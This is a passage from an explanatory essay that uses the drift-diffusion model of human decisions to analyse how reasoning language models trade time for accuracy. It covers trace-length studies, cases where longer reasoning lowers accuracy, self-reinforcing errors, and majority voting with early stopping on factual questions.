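| Gemma 3 27B, self-check and second answer | TriviaQA | 3.7 | about 1 s | about 4 |
| Llama 65B, chain-of-verification | Biographies | 15.5 | 7.5 s | about 2 |
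| GPT-5 Thinking, web search | SimpleQA | 40 | 10 or 30 s | 4 or 1.3 |

The models and tests differ, and the biography score counts correct facts instead of correct answers, so only the large differences mean much. A short self-check gains about as much per second as a ten-second search, but its gains stop after a few points. Search adds 40 points even to a model that has already reasoned. A search would have to take more than three minutes before it gained less per second than Claude Sonnet 4 did from reasoning longer.

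A system could combine the two by searching only when the model rejects its own answer. With Gemma's approval rates, it would search on about nine questions in 100. If each search took ten seconds and 95% of searches gave the right answer, accuracy would rise by about seven points and the average wait would grow by less than a second and a half. But the system would not search on the 17 questions in every 100 where the model approved a wrong answer.

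## How the drift-diffusion model explains slower, better decisions

For over a century, psychologists have studied how people trade speed against accuracy. The drift-diffusion model, their standard account of this tradeoff, predicts how much a given delay should improve accuracy. It also identifies conditions in which a delay has no benefit or makes a decision worse. Psychologists built it to describe quick choices between two options, so it may not fully apply to language models.

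### Judging which way the dots move

In the standard experiment, a person watches dots on a screen. Some move together in one direction while the rest move at random, and the person has to say what that direction is. In *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) showed students 40 dots, four of which moved together towards the top left or top right. Across the groups of students, average response times ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 seconds and accuracy ranged from 72 to 84%.

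According to *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, stronger motion makes people both faster and more accurate on this task, while instructions to be careful make them slower but more accurate. The drift-diffusion model has a separate quantity for each influence.

At any instant, the random dots may happen to move the wrong way, so a single glance is unreliable. Over a longer look, the random movements tend to cancel out and the shared movement adds up. The model represents the evidence gathered so far as a single number, *x*, which starts at 0 and changes by

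d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

In a short time d*t*, the evidence *x* moves by *v* d*t* on average, where *v* is the drift. The term *s* d*W* adds random noise, scaled by *s*. When *x* reaches +*a*, the person chooses the correct direction, and when it reaches −*a*, the wrong one. The threshold *a* represents the person's caution. Seeing the dots and pressing the key also take time, called non-decision time, which the model adds to the decision time.

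The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced this version of the model in 1978. In it, the evidence sometimes wanders for a while before it reaches a threshold, which explains why most response times cluster together while a few are very long. Recordings from monkeys also fit the model. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes how certain neurons fire faster as a decision approaches, and how the moment they reach a fixed rate predicts the response. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply the model or its relatives to traffic, such as when pedestrians cross and drivers brake. Most of these publications did not test their models on new data.

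Two formulas give the average results:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

The term exp(2*va*/*s*²) is the odds of a correct choice. The second formula follows from the first, because tanh(*va*/*s*²) equals 1 minus twice the error rate. The evidence ends at +*a* on correct trials and at −*a* on errors, so on average it moves *a* × (1 − 2 × error rate). Dividing that distance by the drift gives the average decision time.

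With *v* and *s* both equal to 1 and time in seconds, the formulas give these results:

| Threshold | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 s |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 s |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 prevents 15 errors per 100 decisions and adds about half a second to each decision. Raising it from 1 to 2 prevents 10 more and adds another 1.2 seconds. At a threshold of 2, fewer than two errors per 100 decisions remain.

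### Telling people to hurry

If the model is right, telling people to hurry should lower their threshold but not change the drift, because the dots haven't changed. Experiments consistently show the change in threshold, but results for the drift are mixed.

*Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* compared instructions to be accurate with instructions to be fast. The data were more than 100 times as likely if the instructions changed the threshold as if they did not. They were also about 14 times as likely if the instructions had no effect on the drift rate as if they had one. The children had longer non-decision times when told to be accurate.

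In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, by contrast, people told to be accurate on a moving-dots task had both a higher drift and a higher threshold. The drift difference was significant only at the start of training, while the threshold difference lasted several sessions. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* cites similar disagreement in other tasks, where instructions to hurry changed the drift when people had to recognize items they had seen before, but not when they had to tell colors apart.

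A change in drift matters because it adds errors beyond those caused by a lower threshold. Suppose a hurried person lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, which raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. If hurrying also cuts the drift from 1 to 0.8, perhaps because the person pays less attention to the dots, the error rate reaches 31%. *Vision for the blind* calls such results the most challenging findings against the usual assumption, because nothing in the model explains why needing less evidence should make the evidence worse.

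### Why a threshold saves time

The rule of stopping at a threshold is older than the drift-diffusion model. During the Second World War, the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding between two hypotheses as data arrive.

Suppose an urn holds either 60% red balls and 40% blue or the reverse, and both are equally likely. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each one back. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely if the urn is mostly red, so each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. In the test, the person keeps drawing until the odds for either mix reach a level chosen in advance. If they stop when one color is six balls ahead, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favor of that color, and the answer is wrong about 8% of the time.

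This takes 25 draws on average. Someone who fixed the number of draws in advance and chose the majority color would need about 47 to be as accurate. The threshold saves time because the person can stop early after a clear run of one color and keep going when the draws are nearly even. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average.

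Each ball moves the count one step up or down. When the steps become very small and frequent, this random walk becomes the drift-diffusion model. The model is therefore the fastest way to reach a given accuracy when the strength of the evidence is constant. It can produce far fewer errors than a fixed deadline with the same average response time. In the example with *v* and *s* equal to 1, a person with a threshold of 2 takes 1.93 seconds on average and is wrong 1.8% of the time. A person who had to answer after exactly 1.93 seconds every time would be wrong about 8% of the time.

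Bogacz and colleagues compared six models of two-way choice and found that five reduce to the drift-diffusion model under suitable conditions. The exception is the race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first to reach its threshold wins. The race model takes longer to reach the same accuracy because its decision doesn't depend on how much evidence the other option has.

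### When the evidence is absent or misleading

If all the dots move at random, the drift is 0 and the error rate is 50% at every threshold. The mean decision time is then *a*²/*s*², so with *s* = 1, doubling the threshold *a* from 1 to 2 raises it from one second to four without making the person more accurate.

If the evidence is misleading, the drift is negative and waiting makes errors more likely. With a drift of −0.5, the error rate rises from 73% at a threshold of 1 to 88% at a threshold of 2. Noise sometimes pushes a hasty person to the right answer, but waiting longer averages out the noise, so a careful person reaches the wrong answer more reliably.

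Real sets of questions may contain both kinds. The next table assumes that 60% of questions have a drift of 1 and 40% have a drift of −0.5.

| Threshold | Accuracy on helpful evidence | Accuracy on misleading evidence | Overall accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 59% | 0.2 s |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 64% | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 98% | 12% | 64% | 2.4 s |
| 4 | almost 100% | 2% | 61% | 5.5 s |

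As the threshold increases, overall accuracy rises, peaks between thresholds of 1 and 2, and then falls towards 60%, the share of questions with helpful evidence. It falls only because the misleading evidence is weaker than the helpful evidence. Weak evidence takes longer to overcome the noise, so when accuracy on the helpful questions has nearly levelled off, the noise still produces some right answers on the misleading ones. Higher thresholds then remove those lucky answers. If the misleading questions had a drift of −1, overall accuracy would climb steadily towards 60%.

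In Ratcliff's extended version of the model, the drift varies from trial to trial according to a normal distribution. Bogacz and colleagues show that if the average drift is positive, raising the threshold cannot bring the error rate below the share of trials with negative drift. One participant they studied had an average drift of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which makes the drift negative in only about six trials in 10,000. If the standard deviation were also 1, the drift would be negative in 16% of trials. People rarely reach perfect accuracy even with unlimited time. Trials with negative drift could explain this, but Ratcliff also suggested that there may be a limit to how much evidence a person can accumulate.

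Variation in drift can also make wrong answers slower than right ones. At a threshold of 2 in the table above, right answers average 2.0 seconds and wrong ones 3.0, because most wrong answers come from the questions with weaker evidence. Raising the threshold can make a person slower and more accurate overall, even though their slowest answers are the least reliable.

Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, found that people's confidence in a decision seems to reflect the accumulated evidence minus a penalty for the time taken to collect it. The penalty makes sense when people don't know how hard a question is, because evidence that built up slowly probably came from a hard one.

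### Lawyers, engineers and stereotypes

Psychologists can study misleading evidence with problems in which a stereotype and the statistics suggest different answers. For example, someone picks a person at random from a group of 995 lawyers and five engineers, and describes the person as "nerdy". Many people guess that the person is an engineer, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. For that to be the better guess, the description would have to fit engineers more than 199 times as often as it fits lawyers.

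In *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) gave 151 people 240 quick problems of this kind. They varied the group sizes, for example 50 bodybuilders and 950 accountants, and used language models to measure how strongly a word such as "muscular" suggests one group over the other. About 54% of the participants relied mainly on the stereotype, 17% relied mainly on the group sizes, and 28% used both more evenly.

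The researchers then fitted a drift-diffusion model in which the drift is a weighted sum of the two kinds of information. This weighting can turn the drift negative. Suppose that "nerdy" fits engineers ten times as often as lawyers. On a logarithmic scale, the group sizes favor a lawyer by 5.3 and the word favors an engineer by 2.3. Someone who weighs both fully has a drift of 3 towards "lawyer", but giving the group sizes only a fifth of their proper weight produces a drift of about 1.2 towards "engineer", and more time then makes that answer more likely.

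*Thinking in Vain*, a fuller account of the same experiment, examines what happens when biased people become more cautious. The model predicts that the gains in accuracy shrink sharply as the threshold rises, and that biased people will think too briefly where thinking would help most and too long where it would not. In this model, a strong drift produces a quick decision whether it points toward the right answer or the wrong one, so the time a person takes is a poor guide to whether the problem deserved more thought.

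*Thinking in Vain* then tests the prediction on earlier reasoning studies with 2,428 participants in total. Among highly biased people, thinking longer did not substantially increase the number of errors they corrected, which supports the prediction in people outside the original experiment. People who give the group sizes enough weight have a positive drift, so they should still gain from the longer deliberation that a higher threshold brings.

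### When waiting stops paying

Even when the evidence is good, a person who has many decisions to make can spend too long on each. Researchers often judge the balance by the reward rate, the number of right answers per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + *D* + error rate × *P*)

Here *D* is the rest of the time each trial takes, including non-decision time and the pause before the next trial, and *P* is any extra delay after a mistake. The table uses *v* = *s* = 1 and *P* = 0.

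| Threshold | Error rate | Right answers per minute, *D* = 2 s | Right answers per minute, *D* = 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 19.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 19.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 10.0 | 4.3 |

When *D* is two seconds, a very careful person with a threshold of 2 gets no more right answers per minute than someone who guesses at once. The best threshold is about 0.65, which gives 21% errors and 0.33 right answers per second. At that rate, spending another second on one decision means giving up a third of a right answer on others, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 33 percentage points. When *D* is ten seconds, deciding takes up a smaller share of the total time, so the best threshold rises to about 1.45, with 5% errors.

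The best policy also depends on difficulty. When the dots move clearly, a low threshold already gives accurate decisions, and when they move at random, it is best to guess at once, so decisions should take longest on problems of intermediate difficulty. Bogacz and colleagues calculate that the best decision time is longest when the error rate is about 18%, where it is about a fifth as long as the delays between decisions.

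People often don't know how hard a decision is beforehand, but they can learn something about its difficulty while deciding. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time, the problem is probably very hard and more time will probably add little. Calder-Travis and colleagues explain that when the difficulty is unknown at the start, the best threshold falls over time, so the person settles for less evidence the longer the decision takes. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people lower their thresholds this way.

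Under the reward rate, a wrong answer only wastes time. Bogacz and colleagues analyze a version that subtracts a penalty for each error. With *D* at two seconds and one point for a right answer, a penalty of one point raises the best threshold from 0.65 to 1.15 and lowers the error rate from 21% to 9%. With the nine-point penalty suggested earlier for drug doses, the best threshold is 2.2 and the error rate is 1.2%. The average decision then takes 2.2 seconds, nearly six times as long as when errors carry no penalty.

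People adjust their thresholds in the direction the theory predicts. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger penalties for errors raised participants' thresholds, and larger rewards for right answers lowered them. Larger rewards favor quicker decisions because people miss out on more reward for each second they spend deciding.

But people usually wait longer than they should if they want the highest reward rate. Taylor and colleagues ran three moving-dots experiments and analyzed data from 341 participants. Every group was too cautious, including those told to earn as many points per minute as possible. The groups came closer to the best threshold with practice, though tiredness or boredom could also have made them less careful. In earlier work, participants remained slightly too cautious even after receiving specific guidance on how to improve.

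Some of this caution may come from a dislike of being wrong, which the plain reward rate doesn't include. It may also be a sensible response to not knowing the best threshold. In the example with a two-second delay, the best threshold gives 19.9 right answers per minute. Doubling the threshold lowers that rate to 17.9, while cutting the threshold by the same amount, to zero, lowers the rate to 15.

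## Do reasoning models spend time the way people do?

Psychologists built the drift-diffusion model to explain human choices, so it is a useful guide to language models only if the two spend time in similar ways. The best-known evidence that they do comes from MIT, where Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in November 2025 that reasoning models write longer reasoning traces for problems that take people longer. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed volunteers on seven kinds of problem and counted the tokens that the models wrote on the same ones. They used tokens instead of time for the models because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

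People were quickest on arithmetic and slowest on ARC puzzles, in which they work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another and apply it to a new grid. The models' traces were also shortest on arithmetic and longest on ARC. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and reached 0.97 across tasks.

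The second figure rests on only seven points, one for each task, and averages usually correlate better than single cases. Thomas Davidson (2026) found a similar gap in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, using a task with no right answer. He asked 1,854 people and six models which of two social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. The correlation between human time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 when he averaged the decisions by type of slur.

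*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence between the number of reasoning tokens and human response times on questions about invented words, although o4-mini used more tokens on the items that took people longer.

### Three objections and a follow-up

*PNAS* published three critical letters, which Hu and Wang summarize. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Vankov and colleagues found that raising gpt-oss-120b's effort setting changed accuracy little on five of six tasks. They also saw long reasoning traces for problems as easy as 2 + 2, and concluded that trace length may reflect a learned tendency to be wordy. Hu argued that a trace may help the model produce later text without recording the computation that leads to the answer.

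De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was only that people and models both spend more effort on harder problems. That can be true even if people and models solve the problems by different steps, or if the text of a reasoning trace is a poor record of what the model computes.

Hu and Wang then ran both gpt-oss models on six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort. The setting made almost no difference to how well trace length tracked human time, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting. But on arithmetic the setting hardly changed trace length either, so the experiment is weak evidence about what extra reasoning does. Hu and Wang infer that the setting caps the number of tokens, and that training determines how many the model uses on each problem.

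That description doesn't fit factual questions well. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b wrote more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. Working out a sum ends when the total is reached, but a model asked for a date it never stored can keep generating possible years.

Their arithmetic results are better evidence against the objection that the models are simply wordy. They compared easier and harder versions of problems, such as adding two numbers versus three, and the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower on sums that required carrying when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. A general habit of writing a lot would not produce such specific differences.

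### Successes and failures on the same puzzle

Two systems can both spend longer on hard problems but differ in what the extra time achieves. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the MIT data to compare successful attempts with failed ones. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and up to one answer per puzzle from each reasoning model. The reasoning models again wrote longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, showed no such correlation.

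Comparing the average times of successes and failures across all puzzles would be misleading, because hard puzzles take longer and also produce more failures. Suppose ten people each spend 20 seconds on an easy puzzle and nine solve it, while ten others each spend 100 seconds on a hard puzzle and one solves it. The failures average 92 seconds and the successes 28, although successes and failures took equally long on each puzzle.

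Wang removes this effect by giving every puzzle its own baseline:

log(duration) = puzzle baseline + agent baseline + *β* × success + *β*ₘ × success × model + error

"Success" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. The coefficient *β* measures how much longer people take to answer a puzzle correctly than to answer the same puzzle incorrectly, and *β*ₘ measures how much this difference changes for language models. The logarithm lets us compare seconds with tokens because only relative differences count.

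Wang estimated *β*ₘ at −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. The ratio of length on successes to length on failures was therefore about half as large for models as for people. The table also includes the study's two other tasks. Its middle columns come from fitting people and models separately, so they don't exactly match the joint estimate in the last column.

| Task | People's successes, compared with their failures | Models' successes, compared with their failures | *β*ₘ |
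|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC) | 27% longer | 21% shorter | −0.66 |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

The results are least clear for the relational task. When Wang fitted the models' data alone, their correct answers had longer traces than their errors, just as people's correct answers took more time. When he fitted both groups together on the 58 puzzles they shared, the models' correct answers had shorter traces than their errors. The puzzle baselines in the joint fit come mostly from people, who made over 20,000 attempts. Each model made only five to eight errors, too few to establish whether correct answers have longer or shorter traces.

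The ARC result is firmer but has two weaknesses. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between one model's success and another model's failure. A puzzle that is easy for DeepSeek-R1 may be hard for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the puzzle baseline removes only the difficulty they share. The models also rarely succeeded, with QwQ-32B solving 20 of 400 puzzles.

People have to color in their answer cell by cell, which takes time. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. People's successful attempts took 27% longer than their failed ones, and 13% longer after Wang adjusted for the number of edits. Some people probably gave up early, which would shorten the average failed attempt.

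Oddly, the drift-diffusion model accounts for the language models' pattern more easily than for the human one. In the simplest form of the model, right and wrong answers to the same problem take equally long on average. If the drift varies between attempts, wrong answers take longer, as they did for the language models. Explaining the quick failures of people who give up requires some further mechanism.

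None of Wang's three tasks tests recalled facts. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* comes closer, using exam questions on oral and facial surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong, while GPT-4o, which does not reason first, showed no difference in time. The comparison did not control for the difficulty of the questions, so o3's gap could have the same cause as the gap in the invented puzzles. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers also mostly came with shorter and less repetitive traces, but the effects were small and some agents didn't show them, so a long trace is at most weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

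### Experiments in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers have to vary the length of a model's reasoning to learn whether length itself does harm. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this by appending "Wait" to prolong the reasoning of three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They tested the models on school arithmetic problems, harder mathematics and 30 competition problems. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose and then fell on all three sets. In one case, it rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

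Their explanation is that extra reasoning spreads the model's answers more widely. They picture the possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve around one point, and the score for an answer falls off in another bell curve around the truth. If *d* is the distance between the two centers and *S* is the sum of the two variances, then the average score is proportional to

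(1/√*S*) × exp(−*d*²/(2*S*))

With *d* = 2, this gives 0.14 when *S* is 1, 0.30 when *S* is 4 and 0.22 when *S* is 16. If a model's typical answer is wrong, more varied answers help at first because some land near the truth, but with too much variation most land far from it. When Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait" to the smallest model's traces, its answers did become more varied.

In the drift-diffusion model, extra time averages out noise, whereas extra reasoning past a certain point adds it, if Ghosal and colleagues are right. Their account of the early gain, which they call an illusion, is less convincing. Answers to mathematics problems don't lie on a scale where near misses earn partial credit, and a model that goes from 385 tokens to 1,100 may simply have room to finish the calculation.

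*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for cases where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks as reasoning traces grew, so the researchers built five main tasks and added 15 on safety-related behavior. They then classified how each model's performance changed with reasoning length. On the main tasks, they counted a fall in accuracy as a decline only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Because they chose the tasks to find failures, their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

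*Lost in the Noise* (2026) borrowed one of that study's methods, in which a model answers each question five times and the researchers sort its answers by length. This method compares answers by the same model to the same question, which Wang's data did not allow. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When the researchers added misleading passages to the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. Sorting answers by length gives weaker evidence than changing their length, since a model may write a longer answer because it has already made a mistake.

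On ordinary reasoning tasks, the effort settings that companies sell still raise accuracy. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1 Flash model. Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased the model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. This differs from forcing a small model to continue after it has finished, because DeepSeek trained its model to reason at length.

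### An accumulation model fitted to both

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, tested more directly whether language models accumulate evidence as people do. Their game has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes between two and 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable at each turn, and then has to name the biased button. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 in text form.

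People named the right button about 61% of the time, as did GPT-5 mini, the best language model tested. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reasoning models did better in longer games, which provide more evidence, but models with little or no reasoning hardly improved.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each player keeps a running total of the evidence for each button:

new total = (1 − *β*) × old total + evidence from the latest press

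This *β* is unrelated to Wang's. When it is 0, every press counts equally. When it is positive, the player is forgetful, and recent presses count more. When it is negative, the player is "stubborn", and early presses count more. At *β* = −0.2, the first of ten presses counts about five times as much as the last.

The best language models had values close to 0, and higher reasoning effort moved most reasoning models' values toward 0. In one game, the evidence first favored button C and later favored button A. In the fitted model of gpt-oss-20b, the running total switched to A at high effort but stayed with C at low effort.

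This is good evidence that reasoning can help a language model weigh results evenly. But the results came from outside the model, one press at a time, and a reasoning trace lets the model go back over them. The game also fixed the number of presses, so the experiment didn't test how a model decides when it has seen enough.

### Comparing the parts

The effort setting is most like the evidence threshold, since raising either one usually delays the answer. But a threshold sets an amount of evidence, and the time needed to reach it depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. A token budget is closer to a deadline, which produces more errors than a threshold for the same average time. Reasoning models do stop earlier on easy problems than on hard ones, as a threshold would predict, so they seem to have learned some stopping rule in training. However, a higher threshold requires stronger evidence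 for an answer, and higher effort does not always work that way. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions that it had declined at low effort, and got most of them wrong.

Drift corresponds to how strongly a model's stored knowledge favors the truth. The comparison works well as a rough guide. A model recalls a well-known fact quickly and correctly, it does not produce a fact it never stored, however long it reasons, and extra time can do harm when it has stored a misconception. The comparison also fits Aijaz and colleagues' finding that models wrote about twice as much on facts they could not recall as on facts they could.

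The analogy between people and reasoning models is less accurate about what extra time provides. A person judging which way a field of dots is moving gets new information each moment, so if that information favors the right answer on average, they can become as accurate as they like by watching longer. A model answering closed-book consults the same stored knowledge at every step, so its accuracy is limited however long it reasons, as Zhao and colleagues proved.

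Non-decision time, which covers seeing the dots and pressing the key, corresponds to reading the prompt and writing out the final answer. Reading can dominate a person's response time. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length had a correlation of 0.669 with human response time, so the researchers had to remove its influence before comparing thinking times. A language model reads its prompt very quickly, and reasoning tokens don't include the reading. This part of the analogy holds, but it explains little about reliability.

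The standard drift-diffusion model has no counterpart to abstention, because every decision ends in one of two answers. One could add it by counting a decision as an abstention if the evidence hasn't reached the threshold by a deadline. A later deadline would then always mean fewer abstentions, and when the drift is zero, the extra answers would be guesses. That describes gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA but not Grok-3 mini, which abstained more often when it reasoned for longer.

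### Evidence that reinforces itself

The deepest difference is where the evidence comes from. A viewer who begins to favor "left" doesn't change how the dots on a screen move, so the standard model keeps the drift the same whatever evidence has already accumulated. A language model reasoning without search generates its own evidence, and each token depends on the ones before it. An early guess can therefore influence all the later reasoning, as when gpt-oss-20b generated 2005 as a possible year for John Mylopoulos's fellowship and then cited a CV and a website it could not open.

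A small change to the drift-diffusion equation captures this:

d*x* = (*v* + *λx*) d*t* + *s* d*W*

The new term, *λx*, pushes the evidence further in the direction it already leans. Guiomar and colleagues' "stubborn" players follow a step-by-step version of the same rule, with −*β* in place of *λ*.

The table compares constant drift (*λ* = 0) with self-reinforcing evidence (*λ* = 1), with *s* = 1 in both. The first two result columns give the typical size (standard deviation) of the accumulated evidence when the model has stored nothing about the fact (*v* = 0). The last two give accuracy when the stored knowledge favors the truth (*v* = 1) and the model has to choose the answer favored by the accumulated evidence at the time shown.

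| Time | Evidence, constant drift, *v* = 0 | Evidence, self-reinforcing, *v* = 0 | Accuracy, constant drift, *v* = 1 | Accuracy, self-reinforcing, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 84% | 83% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 92% | 89% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 39 | 98% | 92% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,100 | 99.8% | 92% |

When nothing is stored, both versions favor the right one of two answers only half the time. Under constant drift, the evidence stays weak, so a cautious decision maker would still be unsure at time 8 and could abstain. Self-reinforcing evidence becomes overwhelming even though no information has come in. A model that based its confidence on how much support an answer seemed to have would go from "I don't know" to a firm answer, as happened in the Mylopoulos trace.

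The last column may also help explain why accuracy stops rising while traces keep growing. When evidence reinforces itself, the first few steps largely decide the answer, and later steps mostly repeat it. More time then increases confidence in the answer but doesn't correct it when the first steps were wrong.

A constant negative drift could also make longer reasoning worse, as in the earlier example where accuracy rises and then falls. But it would lead the model to the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt, whereas self-reinforcement from a neutral start would lead to different wrong answers depending on which guess came first. The Mylopoulos traces look more like self-reinforcement, since gpt-oss-20b considered entirely different years at low and high effort. The growing variety of answers that Ghosal and colleagues measured also suggests self-reinforcement, though only for one small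 model on mathematics. Some errors surely come from misconceptions stored in the model, and asking the same question many times would help distinguish them from errors caused by self-reinforcement.

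## Drawing several answers, and deciding when to stop

A wrong guess early in a reasoning trace can influence everything the model writes after it. If a system runs the model several times on the same question, each attempt starts afresh, so a bad guess in one can't spread to the others. The system can return the most common answer, or stop sampling when the answers agree. Both methods rely on the assumption that an answer the model keeps giving is probably true, which is safer for school mathematics than for obscure facts.

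### The arithmetic of a vote

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022, calling it self-consistency. They proposed that an answer is more likely to be correct if the model reaches it through several different chains of reasoning.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A vote over an odd number of attempts, *n*, is right when more than half of them are:

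chance that the vote is right = the sum, for *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

| Attempts | Vote right if *p* = 0.6 | Vote right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting picks the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. Its accuracy is 50% with one attempt per question and still 50% with a vote over 101 attempts. Voting only makes the model more consistent, so it gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong.

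When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right year 40% of the time and each of six wrong years 10% of the time, the right year will usually win. But if it gives the right year 30% of the time and one wrong year 40% of the time, the right year will usually lose.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when small models attempted hard science problems, a vote over 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt on most of the problems. The study also tried to predict from only a few attempts which problems would benefit from a vote, but neither the agreement among those attempts nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted this reliably.

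### Fifteen attempts at factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested voting on five of their 14 models, drawing 1, 5, 10 or 15 answers to each question. They ran GPT-5 mini and o3-mini at low effort, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens, and did not limit how long Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reasoned.

Accuracy hardly improved with more attempts. With 15 attempts, o3-mini wrote over 15 times as many reasoning tokens and got almost the same share of questions right. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B gained about one point from the first five attempts and nothing from the next ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily, but only by four points in total.

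However, the share of wrong answers fell for all five models. It fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. When a single attempt was wrong but the vote was not, the vote usually produced an abstention, and otherwise it produced the right answer. Abstentions made up 56.1% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 73.9% for GPT-5 mini, 79.6% for o3-mini, 92.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B.

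A likely reason is that "I don't know" is always the same answer, while wrong guesses differ. Suppose a model has not stored a date, abstains on four attempts out of ten, and otherwise names a different wrong year each time. A single attempt is wrong 60% of the time. In a vote over 15 attempts, "I don't know" gets about six votes and each of the roughly nine years gets one, so "I don't know" wins. Voting does not help in this way if the model has stored a misconception, because the wrong guesses then agree.

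In some of the same models, voting lowered the share of wrong answers while longer reasoning raised it. GPT-5 mini was one of them, though the comparison is approximate because the study's text doesn't specify which question set the votes used. For that model, 15 low-effort attempts take somewhat more tokens than one high-effort trace, but the vote is much quicker for the user because the attempts can run in parallel. For a company that wants fewer false statements and can pay for the tokens, voting looks like the better use of them.

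### Stopping when one answer leads

Drawing fifteen answers is wasteful if the first few already agree. A system can instead draw answers until one leads the next most common by a fixed number of votes. When there are two possible answers, this is the sequential probability ratio test, with each answer from the model treated as an observation.

Suppose the model gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the system doesn't know which is which. Each vote shifts the odds as each ball did, here by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A lead of two votes gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A lead of three gives 64 to 1, which is above 95%. In general, the system can stop when the lead reaches

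*k* = log((1 − *δ*)/*δ*) / log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rounded up

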